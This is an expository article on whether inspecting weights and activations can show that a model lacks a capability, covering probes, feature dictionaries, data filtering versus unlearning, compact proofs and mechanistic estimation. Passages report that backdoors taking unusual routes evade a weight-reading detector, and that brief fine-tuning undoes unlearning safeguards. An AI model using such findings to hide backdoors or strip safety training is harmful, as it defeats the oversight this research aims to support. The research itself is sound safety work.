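A model trained on virology papers and one trained on cookbooks can have the same size, layers and training compute. To tell them apart without relying on their answers, an inspector has to examine the values of the weights or the activations, which are the numbers a network computes while it processes text. If a method finds no sign of the knowledge in question, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the method misses knowledge that is there.

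### Predictors trained on many networks

One approach is to collect many trained networks whose accuracy, or some other property, is known, and train a predictor to infer that property from the weights. Thomas Unterthiner and co-authors did this in 2020 with simple statistics of the weights. Their predictions accounted for at least 98% of the variation in accuracy (R² ≥ 0.98), as Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) recount in *Weight Oracles*, but the networks were small.

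Very different weight files can describe the same function, and a predictor has to handle this. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of swapping two neurons in a layer together with their connections to the next layer, which changes no output. A layer of just 16 neurons can be ordered in about 2 × 10¹³ ways without changing the network's behaviour. Statistics such as the average weight don't depend on the order, but they discard most of what the network has learned.

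Newer predictors multiply a layer's weight matrix by a small set of learned vectors and feed the results to a classifier. *The Reference Matters* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested this on image models fine-tuned on different selections of classes. The predictor had to judge whether a given class was in a model's fine-tuning data. Random guessing would be right half the time, and the predictor was right 79% to 97% of the time, depending on the architecture. Predictors using statistics like Unterthiner's were right 51% to 66% of the time.

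The models in each group had started from the same pretrained weights, and this turned out to matter a great deal. Instead of the raw weight matrix *W*, the predictor uses

$$\Delta_W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$$

where $W_{\text{ref}}$ is either the shared starting point or a reference that the predictor learns, beginning from the group's average. The subtraction removes what all the models have in common and leaves what fine-tuning changed. For one architecture, subtracting the starting weights raised accuracy from 91% to 97%.

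A large model trained from scratch may have no such relatives. Its weights reflect its random starting values, architecture and training recipe as well as its knowledge, and there is no reason to expect a predictor fitted to other families to separate these correctly. Even within a family, the predictor's answer is too narrow to give an upper bound. If it correctly predicts that a model was not fine-tuned on pictures of dogs, the model may still recognise dogs because the family's shared base model already could.

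Applying the method to a dangerous skill would also require a collection of large models labelled as having or lacking it. Models would have to be labelled as lacking the skill because they failed behavioural tests for it. If those tests missed the skill in some of the models, the predictor would learn to miss it too.

### Language models that read weights

A general-purpose language model doesn't need a labelled collection. In 2026 Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as text and asked what each network did. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) repeated the experiments with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, using more attempts per network and grading rules written in advance. Kundu trained new networks for all the tasks in the table, so the two models' results aren't directly comparable.

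| Question about the network | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Which game does it play? | 4 of 4 games | 14 of 20 attempts |
| Which shape does it draw? | 3 of 3 networks | 9 of 15 attempts |
| Which language was it trained on? | 6 of 6 attempts | 5 of 15 attempts |
| Which attention heads copy repeated text? | Exact list for 3 of 3 networks | Main head found in 15 of 15 attempts, often with extra ones |
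| Which of two models was trained to agree with the user? | 0 of 4 attempts | 6 of 6 attempts |

The game-playing networks in Kundu's version had about 13,600 weights each, the text models had 7.1 million, and the models in the last test had 270 million. The last test used only three pairs of models, and Kundu gave Claude the token table, which may have made the test easier.

Claude was much better at recognising a network's structure than at identifying its training data. It answered "English" in all 15 attempts on the text models, although one had been trained on Python code and another on romanised Japanese. Claude estimated an effective vocabulary of 75 to 100 characters for the Python model, compared with 26 to 38 for the others. The larger vocabulary fits source code, but Claude attributed it to something else. When Kundu added dummy inputs and outputs to some small control networks,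 their shape happened to match the well-known game LunarLander, and Claude gave that answer in 26 of 28 attempts.

*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) reports the same tendency with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. One network sorted satellite images into six kinds of land cover with 99.57% accuracy. Claude Opus 5.5 described it, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled the output for trees "frog". Anyone relying on that description would have concluded that the network could not recognise roads or buildings.

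Claude also made the opposite error, crediting a network with an ability it lacked. Ahmed scrambled the weights of another classifier until it did worse than guessing, and Claude still identified it as a classifier of natural colour images, though with only 45% confidence. Claude correctly recognised all ten of Kundu's untrained networks as untrained, and therefore incapable, but people don't need its help to establish that an untrained network is harmless.

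Ahmed allowed no tools, and 125,000 weights may be too many for any reader to follow by hand. In Kundu's tests of the text models, Claude could run calculations on the weights. Some help of this kind is unavoidable with larger models, because each weight takes about 2.6 tokens even in the most compact format Kundu measured. Printing Gemma 3 1B would take about 2.6 billion tokens.

Kabra and colleagues instead trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to read the weights of one-layer transformers with about 2,000 parameters each. They first taught it to reproduce a transformer's calculations. When the language model had to compute a whole block of a transformer in one pass, its accuracy stayed at 45%, which it could reach without using that block's weights. Its accuracy reached 99% on unseen transformers once ordinary code handled the steps between the matrix multiplications.

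They then trained a reader to answer questions about harmless abnormalities, such as dead neurons, and tested whether it could detect backdoors, which are hidden rules that make a network give an attacker's chosen output when a trigger appears in the input. On standard backdoors, the reader achieved an AUROC of 0.93, meaning it rated a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one 93% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It could catch 94% of these backdoors with a false alarm rate of 20% on clean networks.

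At those rates, if one network in ten has a standard backdoor, a clean result lowers the probability of one from 10% to below 1%. That would be useful evidence, but its strength depends on the kind of backdoor. The AUROC fell to 0.74 for a backdoor that takes a different route through the network. In one comparison on the standard kind, a hand-written statistical detector scored 0.93 and the reader scored 0.89, but the detector scored 0.45 on a faint version, which is worse than guessing. The reader also missed one backdoor that had barely changed the weights.

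Gemma 3 1B is about 500,000 times as large as these subjects. Kabra and colleagues expect that feeding in all the weights will take too much computation beyond a few million parameters. Nobody has shown that compressing the weights would preserve the signs of a backdoor, let alone those of a skill.

### A low score with a visible cause

Access to the weights can also show that a low test score is misleading. Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small reasoning model, scored 6.7% on MATH-500 in Kundu's tests. Every answer it finished was correct, but about 93% of its answers reached the limit of 32,768 tokens, nearly all of them repeating phrases that began with "Wait".

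Kundu gave Claude the model's weights and let it run the model on up to 50 batches of practice problems. Claude edited 6,144 weights, or 0.0008% of the total, to make the model less likely to write "Wait" and more likely to end its reasoning. The score rose to 58.1%. Slightly over a quarter of the gain came from a part of the edit that has the same effect as sampling more randomly, so an evaluator could have obtained that part of the gain without changing the weights. Takehi and colleagues had reached 48.1% by removing a pattern associated with looping from two middle layers.

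Taking 6.7% as the model's ceiling would have underestimated it by more than 50 points. Neither Claude nor Astra found an edit that clearly helped Gemma 3 270M, which rarely loops. This makes it less likely that a similar obstacle is holding Gemma back, but each search used only about 25 batches, and failing to elicit a capability does not show that the model lacks it.

### Knowledge that a model does not write down

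A probe is a small classifier that predicts something about the text a model is processing from the model's activations. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) used probes to test whether models contain facts that they fail to state. They gave three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions, such as who published a song or wrote a book, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. If the sample didn't include the correct answer, they added it.

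They measured knowledge by how well a scoring method ranks the candidates:

$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the correct answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer}}$$

Gekhman and colleagues scored each answer in three ways. The first was the probability that the model would write the answer. The second was the probability that the model would reply "True" when asked whether the answer was true. The third was the output of a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. They trained the probe on other questions so that it could not learn the answers being tested.

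For example, they asked Gemma 2 9B which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. Their illustration lists two correct and four incorrect answers, which form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. Scoring answers by the model's probability of writing them ranked three pairs correctly, asking the model to judge them ranked five correctly, and using the probe ranked all eight correctly. The reference answer, "Volvo Buses", did not appear in any of 1,000 samples.

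On average, *K* was 40% higher with the probe than with the best method based on the model's outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model had never generated it. Under stricter conditions, which also excluded reworded versions of the correct answer from the samples, the figure was 7.2%.

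Picking an answer from a list can be easier than producing it. When Gekhman and colleagues let the probe choose among the model's own samples, accuracy rose only from 21.2% to 23.7%, but it would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been on the list. People who have the weights can often write the list themselves, for instance from a catalogue of manufacturers or chemicals, and let a probe choose. These hidden facts therefore count towards the capabilities of an openly released model, even though 1,000 attempts failed to produce them.

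A successful probe, like a successful prompt, raises the lower bound on what the model knows, but a failed probe does little to lower the upper bound. Gekhman and colleagues note that there are a vast number of possible ways to read a model's internal values, and they tried only one type. For example, if a model encodes a fact in whether two activations have the same sign, a linear probe can correctly classify at most three of the four sign combinations.

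A more complicated probe could handle all four, but it could also learn the task itself. The activations usually retain much of the question, so a large enough probe could work out the answer from the question without using the model's knowledge. A simple probe can miss knowledge the model has, so neither kind of probe can cleanly test whether that knowledge is absent.

Someone also has to train the probe on questions with known answers. That is easy for record labels but much harder for an unfamiliar method of attacking a computer network, which the inspector may not know to ask about.

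### What feature dictionaries leave out

Feature dictionaries avoid the need to choose a question in advance. A training procedure looks for a large set of patterns such that a few of them, added together, approximately reproduce the activations on any given token:

$$x = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i + \varepsilon(x)$$

Here *x* is the list of activations, *b* is a constant, $d_i$ is the pattern for feature *i*, and $f_i(x)$ is how strongly that feature is active, which is zero for almost all features. The remainder ε(*x*) is what the dictionary does not reproduce. Researchers look at the texts that activate each feature and try to work out what it represents. An inspector could then search for features related to pathogens or software flaws.

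In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Anthropic researchers built dictionaries of this kind for one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. The dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Some of the rest may be noise, but some is knowledge. For example, Claude could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their largest dictionary. Anyone who concluded from a missing feature that Claude didn't know a borough would have been wrong about the other 40%.

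Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing. The largest dictionary had about 12 million working features, and a concept was more likely than not to have one only if it appeared at least about once in 12 million tokens. At that rate, covering concepts that appear once in a billion tokens would take around a billion features. Training reduces the average size of ε(*x*), so a pattern that hardly ever occurs has little effect on what the dictionary learns. Specialised knowledge about weapons is likely to be rare in this sense.

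Even a complete dictionary of a model's features would not by itself show what the model can do with them. A feature for viruses shows that the model represents the topic, but not that it can plan an experiment. A model could also multiply numbers without having any single feature that an inspector would label as multiplication. To rule out a skill, an inspector would have to understand how the features interact, which amounts to reverse engineering the network.

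### Removing knowledge afterwards or never teaching it

Developers can also try to ensure that a model lacks certain knowledge, instead of inspecting it for gaps. Unlearning methods train a finished model to lose particular knowledge, while data filtering keeps that knowledge out of the training text. Models produced by the two methods can get similar test scores but respond very differently to retraining.

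Unlearning tends to hide knowledge more than erase it. Che and colleagues found that tampering restored most of the biology knowledge that unlearning had seemed to remove. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites many other studies in which at most several hundred steps of fine-tuning undid such safeguards.

To test filtering, O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. They compiled a list of technical terms from papers related to biological threats and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. The strictest filter discarded all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training set. In the last stage of training, a milder version used a small language model to identify and keep harmless flagged documents. Filtering took less than 1% of the training compute.

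The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the test scored each possible answer separately, and their general abilities did not noticeably suffer. They did somewhat better than guessing on multiple-choice questions, but those scores are hard to interpret because always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% on the original version of the test. O'Brien and colleagues removed many of the guessable questions for this reason.

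Filtering differed from unlearning when the researchers retrained the models. They compared it with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal processing of unwanted topics. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text, with no special biology content, quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores. The filtered models also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of text related to biological threats.

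This is probably because retraining an unlearned model only has to restore access to knowledge the weights still contain, which can take very little information. With a filtered model, the attacker has to supply the knowledge, which makes the attack harder but not impossible. The 305 million tokens were less than 0.1% of the original training data, and each attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs. A well-funded group could do far more retraining, so the experiment supports an upper bound only for the amount tested.

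Filtering also did not stop the models from doing well on biology questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer. Circuit breaking partly prevented this, and models with both safeguards resisted several attacks better than models with only one. But no combination withstood fine-tuning followed by questions with the passage supplied. O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false biology documents to the training data. This often raised the filtered models' scores instead of lowering them, perhaps because it made the models more familiar with the style of the test.

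### Why a filtered model may still be able to hack

Moonshot, a Chinese AI developer, tried filtering on a much more capable model. The Next Web's article *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from the training data. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor had scored 33%, so the filtered model kept most of the improvement.

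Moonshot's model, filter and test all differed from those of O'Brien and colleagues, so the difference in results can't be attributed to any one cause. It is consistent, though, with the distinction between storing facts and learning procedures. A model that has never read which mutation makes a virus more transmissible can't easily deduce it. Hacking depends heavily on reading code, understanding how systems work and trying things until one succeeds. A model can learn all of these from ordinary programming, so removing descriptions of attacks leaves most of these skills in place.

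A record of the training data is limited in what it can prove, but for arbitrary facts, a good record is better evidence of absence than anything an inspector can currently extract from the weights of a large model. If a laboratory draws a random key after training ends, the weights cannot contain it, so no prompt or probe will reveal it. The record explains why the key is absent, whereas a search of the weights could fail because the inspector used the wrong method.

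The record is weaker for published science because filters make mistakes. In the main training set of O'Brien and colleagues, about 92% of documents contained fewer than two listed terms and passed without further checks. A few stray documents may not matter much, since the models in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments needed many exposures to store facts efficiently. But a systematic gap in the filter, such as missing all the papers in one foreign language, could matter a lot.

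The record also has to cover synthetic text and any teacher model. A teacher trained on unfiltered data can pass on what the filter removed. An outsider with only the weights can't confirm that the developer's record is complete or truthful.

Even an accurate record proves little about skills such as hacking. If Moonshot documented the removal of every file about cyberattacks, the model would still score 81%.

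Retraining can partly test a claim that a model lacks some knowledge. A developer could measure how many examples the filtered model needs to learn the missing facts, then compare that with how many a similar model needs if it has certainly never encountered them, or with how many the filtered model needs to learn invented facts of the same kind. If the filtered model needs far fewer examples to learn the real facts, either the filter let some of them through or the model could already deduce part of the answer.

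## Reverse engineering and formal proof

Retraining measures how much a model still has to learn but does not explain how the model works. If researchers understood the procedure that a network's weights carry out, they could in principle prove how well the network performs on untested inputs. So far they have done this only for networks far smaller than any language model. Their proofs also mostly show that a network does its task well, whereas showing that a network lacks a capability requires proving that it does a task badly.

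### Proofs about finding the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. The networks differed only in their random seeds. Each had only one layer, an attention layer with one head. On average, they got 99.92% of the roughly 17 million possible inputs right.

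The computation in such a network splits into three paths:

- The attention path sets how much weight each of the four numbers gets.
- The copying path converts the numbers that get weight into scores for the 64 possible answers.
- The direct path carries the last number straight to the output, bypassing attention.

Gross and colleagues examined the weights on each path and found that the attention a number gets rises about 3.4-fold each time the number increases by 1. It hardly depends on the order of the list or on which number comes last. If a list contains 20 and 30, the 30 gets about 230,000 times as much attention as the 20. The copying path then gives the highest score to whichever number got the attention, except for some numbers below about 7. The direct path contributes very little. The network therefore finds the largest number by attending almost exclusively to it and copying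 it.

This description comes from looking at the weights and does not guarantee anything yet. The guarantee has two parts. One is a calculation *b* that takes the weights *W* and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument that, for any weights in this architecture, the number is no higher than the network's true average score:

$$b(W) \le \mathbb{E}_x\left[f(W, x)\right]$$

Here *x* is a random list, and *f* is 1 if the network answers correctly and 0 otherwise. The argument is the same for all 151 networks, so only the calculation has to be repeated for each. Gross and colleagues measured the length of a proof by the number of operations in that calculation.

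The simplest calculation is to run the network on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes about 2⁴⁷ (140 trillion) operations. Each extra number in the list multiplies the number of inputs by 64, and four was the longest list Gross and colleagues could feasibly test this way.

A shorter proof uses the split into paths. Attention produces a weighted average, so a list behaves like a mixture of simpler lists that have the same largest and last numbers and at most one other number. For example, the list 31, 50, 12, 7 behaves like a mixture of lists such as 31, 50, 31, 7 and 12, 50, 12, 7. If the network is right on all the simpler lists, it must be right on the mixture, so the calculation checks only the simpler lists and assumes that the numbers come in the least favourable order. It also computes each path's contributions once and reuses them. The number of cases grows with the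 cube of the vocabulary size, and the calculation takes 2²⁵ operations, about four million times fewer than running every input. It proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. The missing 4.6 points are mostly inputs that the network gets right but that the calculation could not confirm.

Still shorter proofs avoid checking every combination of three numbers. They assume that the list contains whichever number well below the largest would do the most harm, and they take the worst case for the direct path separately. Gross and colleagues call this general approach pessimal ablation, meaning that everything the explanation leaves out is set to the values that would hurt performance most.

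| Calculation | Operations | Accuracy it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.92% |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also take separate worst cases | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, without regrouping | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The last two rows show how much a little understanding can help. Suppose two parts of a network both depend on the last number in the list. If that number is 5, the first part adds 10 points to the right answer's lead and the second subtracts 10. If it is 6, the effects are reversed. The two effects always cancel, but adding their separate worst cases gives −20, which would require the last number to be 5 and 6 at once. Someone who knows which contributions depend on the last number can add them together before taking the worst case, which gives the correct total of 0. For the real networks, this kind of regrouping doubled the accuracy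 that Gross and colleagues could prove, with about the same amount of computation.

Altogether they tried 102 versions of the calculation and tested the approach on another 604 networks trained on lists of different lengths. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker bounds. Among proofs of equal length, the bounds were tighter for networks that followed the simple explanation more closely.

Proofs can therefore help to judge explanations, which interpretability research badly needs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, describe a case in which two research groups explained how networks do the same algorithmic task and proposed mechanisms that contradict each other. They compared four methods of explaining networks, including feature dictionaries, against criteria from the philosophy of science, such as accuracy and simplicity. They concluded that compact proofs take account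 of many of these criteria and are a promising approach. This is a case for developing the method further, and does not show that it works on larger networks. (Jaburi had contributed to one of the proofs by Gross and colleagues.)

### Errors that compound

The main obstacle to extending these proofs to larger networks already appears in these small ones. The attention path multiplies several weight matrices together, and in the product one pattern, which tracks the size of a number, is about 620 times as strong as the next. Replacing the product with that pattern alone causes very little error, but computing the product is one of the steps that a short proof is meant to avoid. When Gross and colleagues instead simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, their bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too high, and the accuracy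 they could prove fell to practically nothing.

If 1,000 independent errors of similar size feed into one value, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 32 times the size of a single error. In the worst case, it is 1,000 times. A proof that assumed the worst case in each of ten layers could overestimate the final error by a factor of roughly 10¹⁵, because the overestimate of about 32 times per layer multiplies across layers.

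The errors in a real network usually cancel to a large extent, but to use this in a proof, someone has to show that they cancel in that particular network. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of the cancellation that a person could understand. They suggest that researchers might have to give up worst-case guarantees and reason about what typically happens instead.

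### Turning the bound around

All the proofs in the table bound accuracy from below, and only running every input also bounds it from above. The template itself works in both directions, because it allows any score. If *f* is replaced by the error, 1 − *f*, a calculation *b′* that never exceeds the average error gives

$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[f(W, x)\right] \le 1 - b'(W)$$

The worst case then reverses as well. The calculation has to assume that everything unexplained helps the network as much as it possibly could.

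Such a proof can be very short if something in the network blocks the right answer. Suppose training had gone wrong and the direct path gave the answer 63 a lead of 100 points over every other answer, while attention could change the difference between two answers by at most 50 points. The network would then say 63 every time. It would be right only when the list contained a 63, which happens in

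$$1 - \left(\tfrac{63}{64}\right)^4 \approx 6.1\%$$

of cases. Nobody would have to run the network on a single list to establish this.

In the networks that find the largest number, the copying path gives the right answer a lead large enough to survive fairly pessimistic assumptions about the rest of the network. Most networks that lack a skill probably just guess, so no answer has a large lead, and even a small unexplained contribution could tip the result towards the right one. Unless the explanation accounts for nearly everything such a network does, the calculation has to allow for a high score.

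Proving that a network cannot do a task also requires a formal definition of the task. "Output the largest of four numbers" can be defined formally, but there is no formula for whether a text would help someone make a pathogen. A developer could use a second network to grade the answers, but the proof would then have to cover the grader too. If the grader missed some dangerous answers, the first network might still be able to produce them even if the proof were correct.

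Then there is the matter of covering every prompt. The proofs by Gross and colleagues are about the average over all lists, whereas the definition of an upper bound concerns the best permitted use. An average does limit the best case, since no single use can score more than all uses together:

$$\max_{u \in C} S(u) \le |C| \cdot \bar{S}$$

where |*C*| is the number of permitted uses and $\bar{S}$ is their average score. For Gemma 3 1B, with more than 10^170,000 possible inputs, the average would have to be below about 10^−170,000 before this ruled out a single prompt that always works. An inability proof therefore has to treat the prompt as it treats the unexplained parts of the network, by assuming the most favourable one. The imaginary network that always says 63 passes this test, because its mistake does not depend on the input.

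Finally, *b*(*W*) applies to only one set of weights, so fine-tuning the network would require a new calculation. Ruling out a skill in advance under every permitted kind of fine-tuning would require a proof that covers all the weights that could result.

### Ten weights, 32 weights and 432 weights

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* shows how little of a network researchers can currently explain completely. The center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI safety, released a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters that do simple tasks with lists of numbers. Its researchers have spent the most time on a family of recurrent networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

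The version with 10 parameters reads two numbers, $x_0$ and then $x_1$, so the second-largest is simply the smaller one. By studying the trained weights, the researchers were able to build a perfect version by hand in which every weight is +1 or −1. After reading the first number, it stores the two values max($x_0$, 0) and max(−$x_0$, 0). After reading the second, it replaces them with

$$u = \max(x_1 - x_0,\, 0), \qquad v = \max(x_0 - x_1,\, 0)$$

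The network gives position 0 the score *u* − *v* and position 1 the score *v* − *u*. For the numbers 3 and 5, *u* is 2 and *v* is 0. Position 0 scores 2 and position 1 scores −2, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3.

The trained network's weights have the same signs but different sizes. The score for position 1 minus the score for position 0 is always of the form

$$\Delta = a_0 x_0 - a_1 x_1$$

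with positive coefficients that depend on which of six wedge-shaped regions of the plane contains the point ($x_0$, $x_1$). In four of the regions, the coefficients are unequal, but only in the direction that favours the right answer. The other two regions lie along the line $x_0 = x_1$, where the numbers are nearly the same. There the coefficients have to match, and they do so to about one part in 2,048.

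Because of this small mismatch, the line at which the network changes its answer is slightly tilted, and it gets the points between that line and $x_0 = x_1$ wrong. These points form two thin wedges with a combined angle of about 1/2,048 of a radian. The inputs come from a bell curve that is the same in all directions, so the error rate is that angle divided by a full circle:

$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2048} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}$$

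This agrees with the measured error rate. The calculation took only a handful of operations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs to reach the same precision. Since the calculation can be made exact, it also gives an upper bound on the network's accuracy of about 99.992% on inputs of this kind.

The researchers also test whether an explanation is complete by counting the bits of unexplained coincidence that remain, a method they call surprise accounting. Checking the signs of all ten weights and the sizes of four of them contributes 14 bits, comparing the coefficients in four regions adds 4, and the close match in the other two adds about 22. The total of 40 bits is plausibly about as much selection as training put into the weights, so they consider the network fully understood.

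The next network they studied has 32 parameters, reads three numbers and is right 98.5% of the time. There were too many regions to check one by one, so they used approximate symmetries to reduce the number. They believe they "more-or-less" understand the network, and they built a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

The researchers could not fully explain a network with 432 parameters that reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. One of its 16 internal values approximately tracks the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others approximate the maximum with a different number left out, which helps find the second-largest number because it becomes the maximum when the largest is left out. This explains five of the 16 values. Most of the other 11 are more densely connected, and the errors in the approximations grow as the researchers add more of the network to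 the explanation. They used the idea to build a larger network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they could not use it to calculate the trained network's accuracy.

Gemma 3 1B has over two million times as many parameters as this 432-parameter network, and language models can easily do the tasks in *AlgZoo*. The researchers would consider it a major breakthrough just to estimate the network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does.

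### Estimates that do not rely on samples

That goal is weaker than a proof. A mechanistic estimate is a figure for a network's average behaviour deduced from its structure rather than inferred from sampled runs. For a network that chooses among ten answers, 10% accuracy would be a very crude mechanistic estimate.

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that outputs 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of $2^n$ possible inputs, although a simple argument from its structure suggests an average output of 0. Sampling would estimate the average as 1, whereas a mechanistic estimator would give $100/2^n$, because it includes the 100 known outputs but has no structural basis for assuming that the others are similar. To give the right answer, it needs an explanation of why the other outputs are similar.

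A good explanation of how a system works can give far better estimates of the probability of rare events than sampling. Suppose a system does something catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If the system's structure shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling the three conditions separately takes about three million runs, while waiting for the catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

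The center's matching sampling principle is a conjecture that something like this is always possible. Let *θ* be the network's parameters, *π* an explanation whose length is at most proportional to theirs, and *c* a randomly chosen question about the network. The conjecture is that for every architecture *M* there is a mechanistic estimator *G* such that for every *θ* there is a *π* with

$$\mathbb{E}_c\left[\left(G(\theta, \pi, c, \varepsilon) - \mathbb{E}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right)^2\right] \le \varepsilon^2\, \mathbb{E}_c\left[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\right]$$

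The right-hand side is the error from averaging 1/ε² sampled runs, and the estimator is allowed only about as much time as those runs would take. The question *c* varies because, if there were only one question, the explanation could simply contain the answer.

An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so the center also has a version in which a second program tracks the network during training and builds the explanation as it goes. This program may take about as long as training. Nobody expects people to be able to read the result, which could be as large and incomprehensible as the network.

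It is still an open question whether mechanistic estimates can always at least match sampling. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues had hoped for a stronger result, that such estimates could always beat sampling by a small (logarithmic) factor. In *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (December 2026), they reported estimators that do so for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of the possible settings satisfies a random *k*-SAT formula, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim.

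### Random networks and rare events

The clearest success so far is with untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons (stacks of layers without attention) whose weights are chosen at random. The task is to estimate the network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution.

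Their method passes a description of the whole range of possible inputs through the network, one layer at a time. Consider a single neuron that replaces negative values with zero. If its input follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is exactly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.399$$

Getting within about 1% of this figure by sampling would take some 21,000 runs.

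With many neurons, the method also has to track how their values vary together. In a wide random network, each value is the sum of many small contributions, so it nearly follows a bell curve, and averages and correlations between pairs of neurons capture most of how the values are distributed. Wu and colleagues add corrections called cumulants, which measure how far the values depart from bell curves. Tracking cumulants that involve more neurons at once makes the estimate more accurate but takes much more computation.

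They proved that, for a fixed number of layers, their best method reaches a small target error ε in time proportional to *n*/ε², where *n* is the width of the network. Sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε². The theorem covers only sufficiently wide networks whose neurons have a polynomial response, but experiments with ordinary neurons gave similar results. At a width of 256, the best versions needed about 1,000 times less computation than sampling with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times less with four. With eight layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations. The researchers made little effort to optimise the program, which often takes longer to run than sampling.

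The gains on rare events matter more for an upper bound. Wu and colleagues tested these by estimating how often an output in a four-layer network exceeds a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. If none of that many runs exceeds the threshold, sampling can only show that the probability is likely below about 0.05%. The mechanistic estimate had a typical error of under 30% even for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it beat all the alternatives they tried down to about one in 50 million.

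A method that did this for a language model could reveal a skill that appears too rarely for testers to ever see. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the center hopes to use such estimates. Researchers would record the structure that training adds to a model, use it to estimate the probability of a catastrophic failure, and then train the model to lower that estimate, all without needing an example of the failure.

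### What the contest showed about depth

The gains shrink quickly as networks get deeper. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* acknowledged that the center's methods break down with depth and invited others to improve them in a contest. Entrants wrote programs that took the weights of a random network and estimated its average outputs within a fixed computing budget. They could use any method, including sampling, though the center strongly expected the best possible method not to use it.

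In the first competitive phase, which used networks of 32 layers and a width of 256, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). For the second phase, which closed in October, the organisers halved the number of layers and quadrupled the width to give mechanistic methods a better chance.

*A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), a survey written by a participant with the help of a language model, collects measurements that explain the result. The gain from one of the center's own methods, which tracks cumulants involving up to three neurons at once, fell from 46-fold with four layers to 1.3-fold with 32, where the method also became unstable. In simpler versions of the method, each layer adds a small error to the estimated averages, and these errors accumulate because later layers neither shrink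 nor amplify them. This is a milder form of the problem that Gross and colleagues had with their proofs. Several teams found that calculations from the weights were more useful as an aid to sampling than as a replacement. One team used a mechanistic estimate for the sixth layer to correct for chance variation in its samples, which made sampling 2.4 times as efficient.

The survey covers only methods that entrants chose to publish, and most of the high scorers did not publish theirs, so it is weak evidence about what is possible. The top two entries had errors too small for any published technique to explain, but both disappeared from the ranking when the organisers rescored the entries, according to a later update to *A technique census of Phase 1*.

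### From random networks to trained ones

Random networks are the easy case because nobody has selected their weights for anything. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) compares them to the base case of a proof by induction, in which the harder step would be to update the estimate after each training update. Training can make particular combinations of many neurons important, and a method that tracks only averages and the simplest correlations would miss them. The other problems for which the center has good estimates, such as those in *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026), also have random parameters and no learned ones.

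In 2025 the center reported a partial solution for networks with an extremely wide hidden layer and two layers of weights, only the second of which is trained. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates instead of samples to train a small network to imitate a random one. The method worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates get worse once the weights are no longer random.

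Even a good estimator for trained networks would not provide a proof. Wu and colleagues' guarantee covers the average error over many random networks, so the estimate for any one network could be far off. A proof has to account for everything the explanation leaves out, whereas a mechanistic estimate treats what it leaves out as if it were random.

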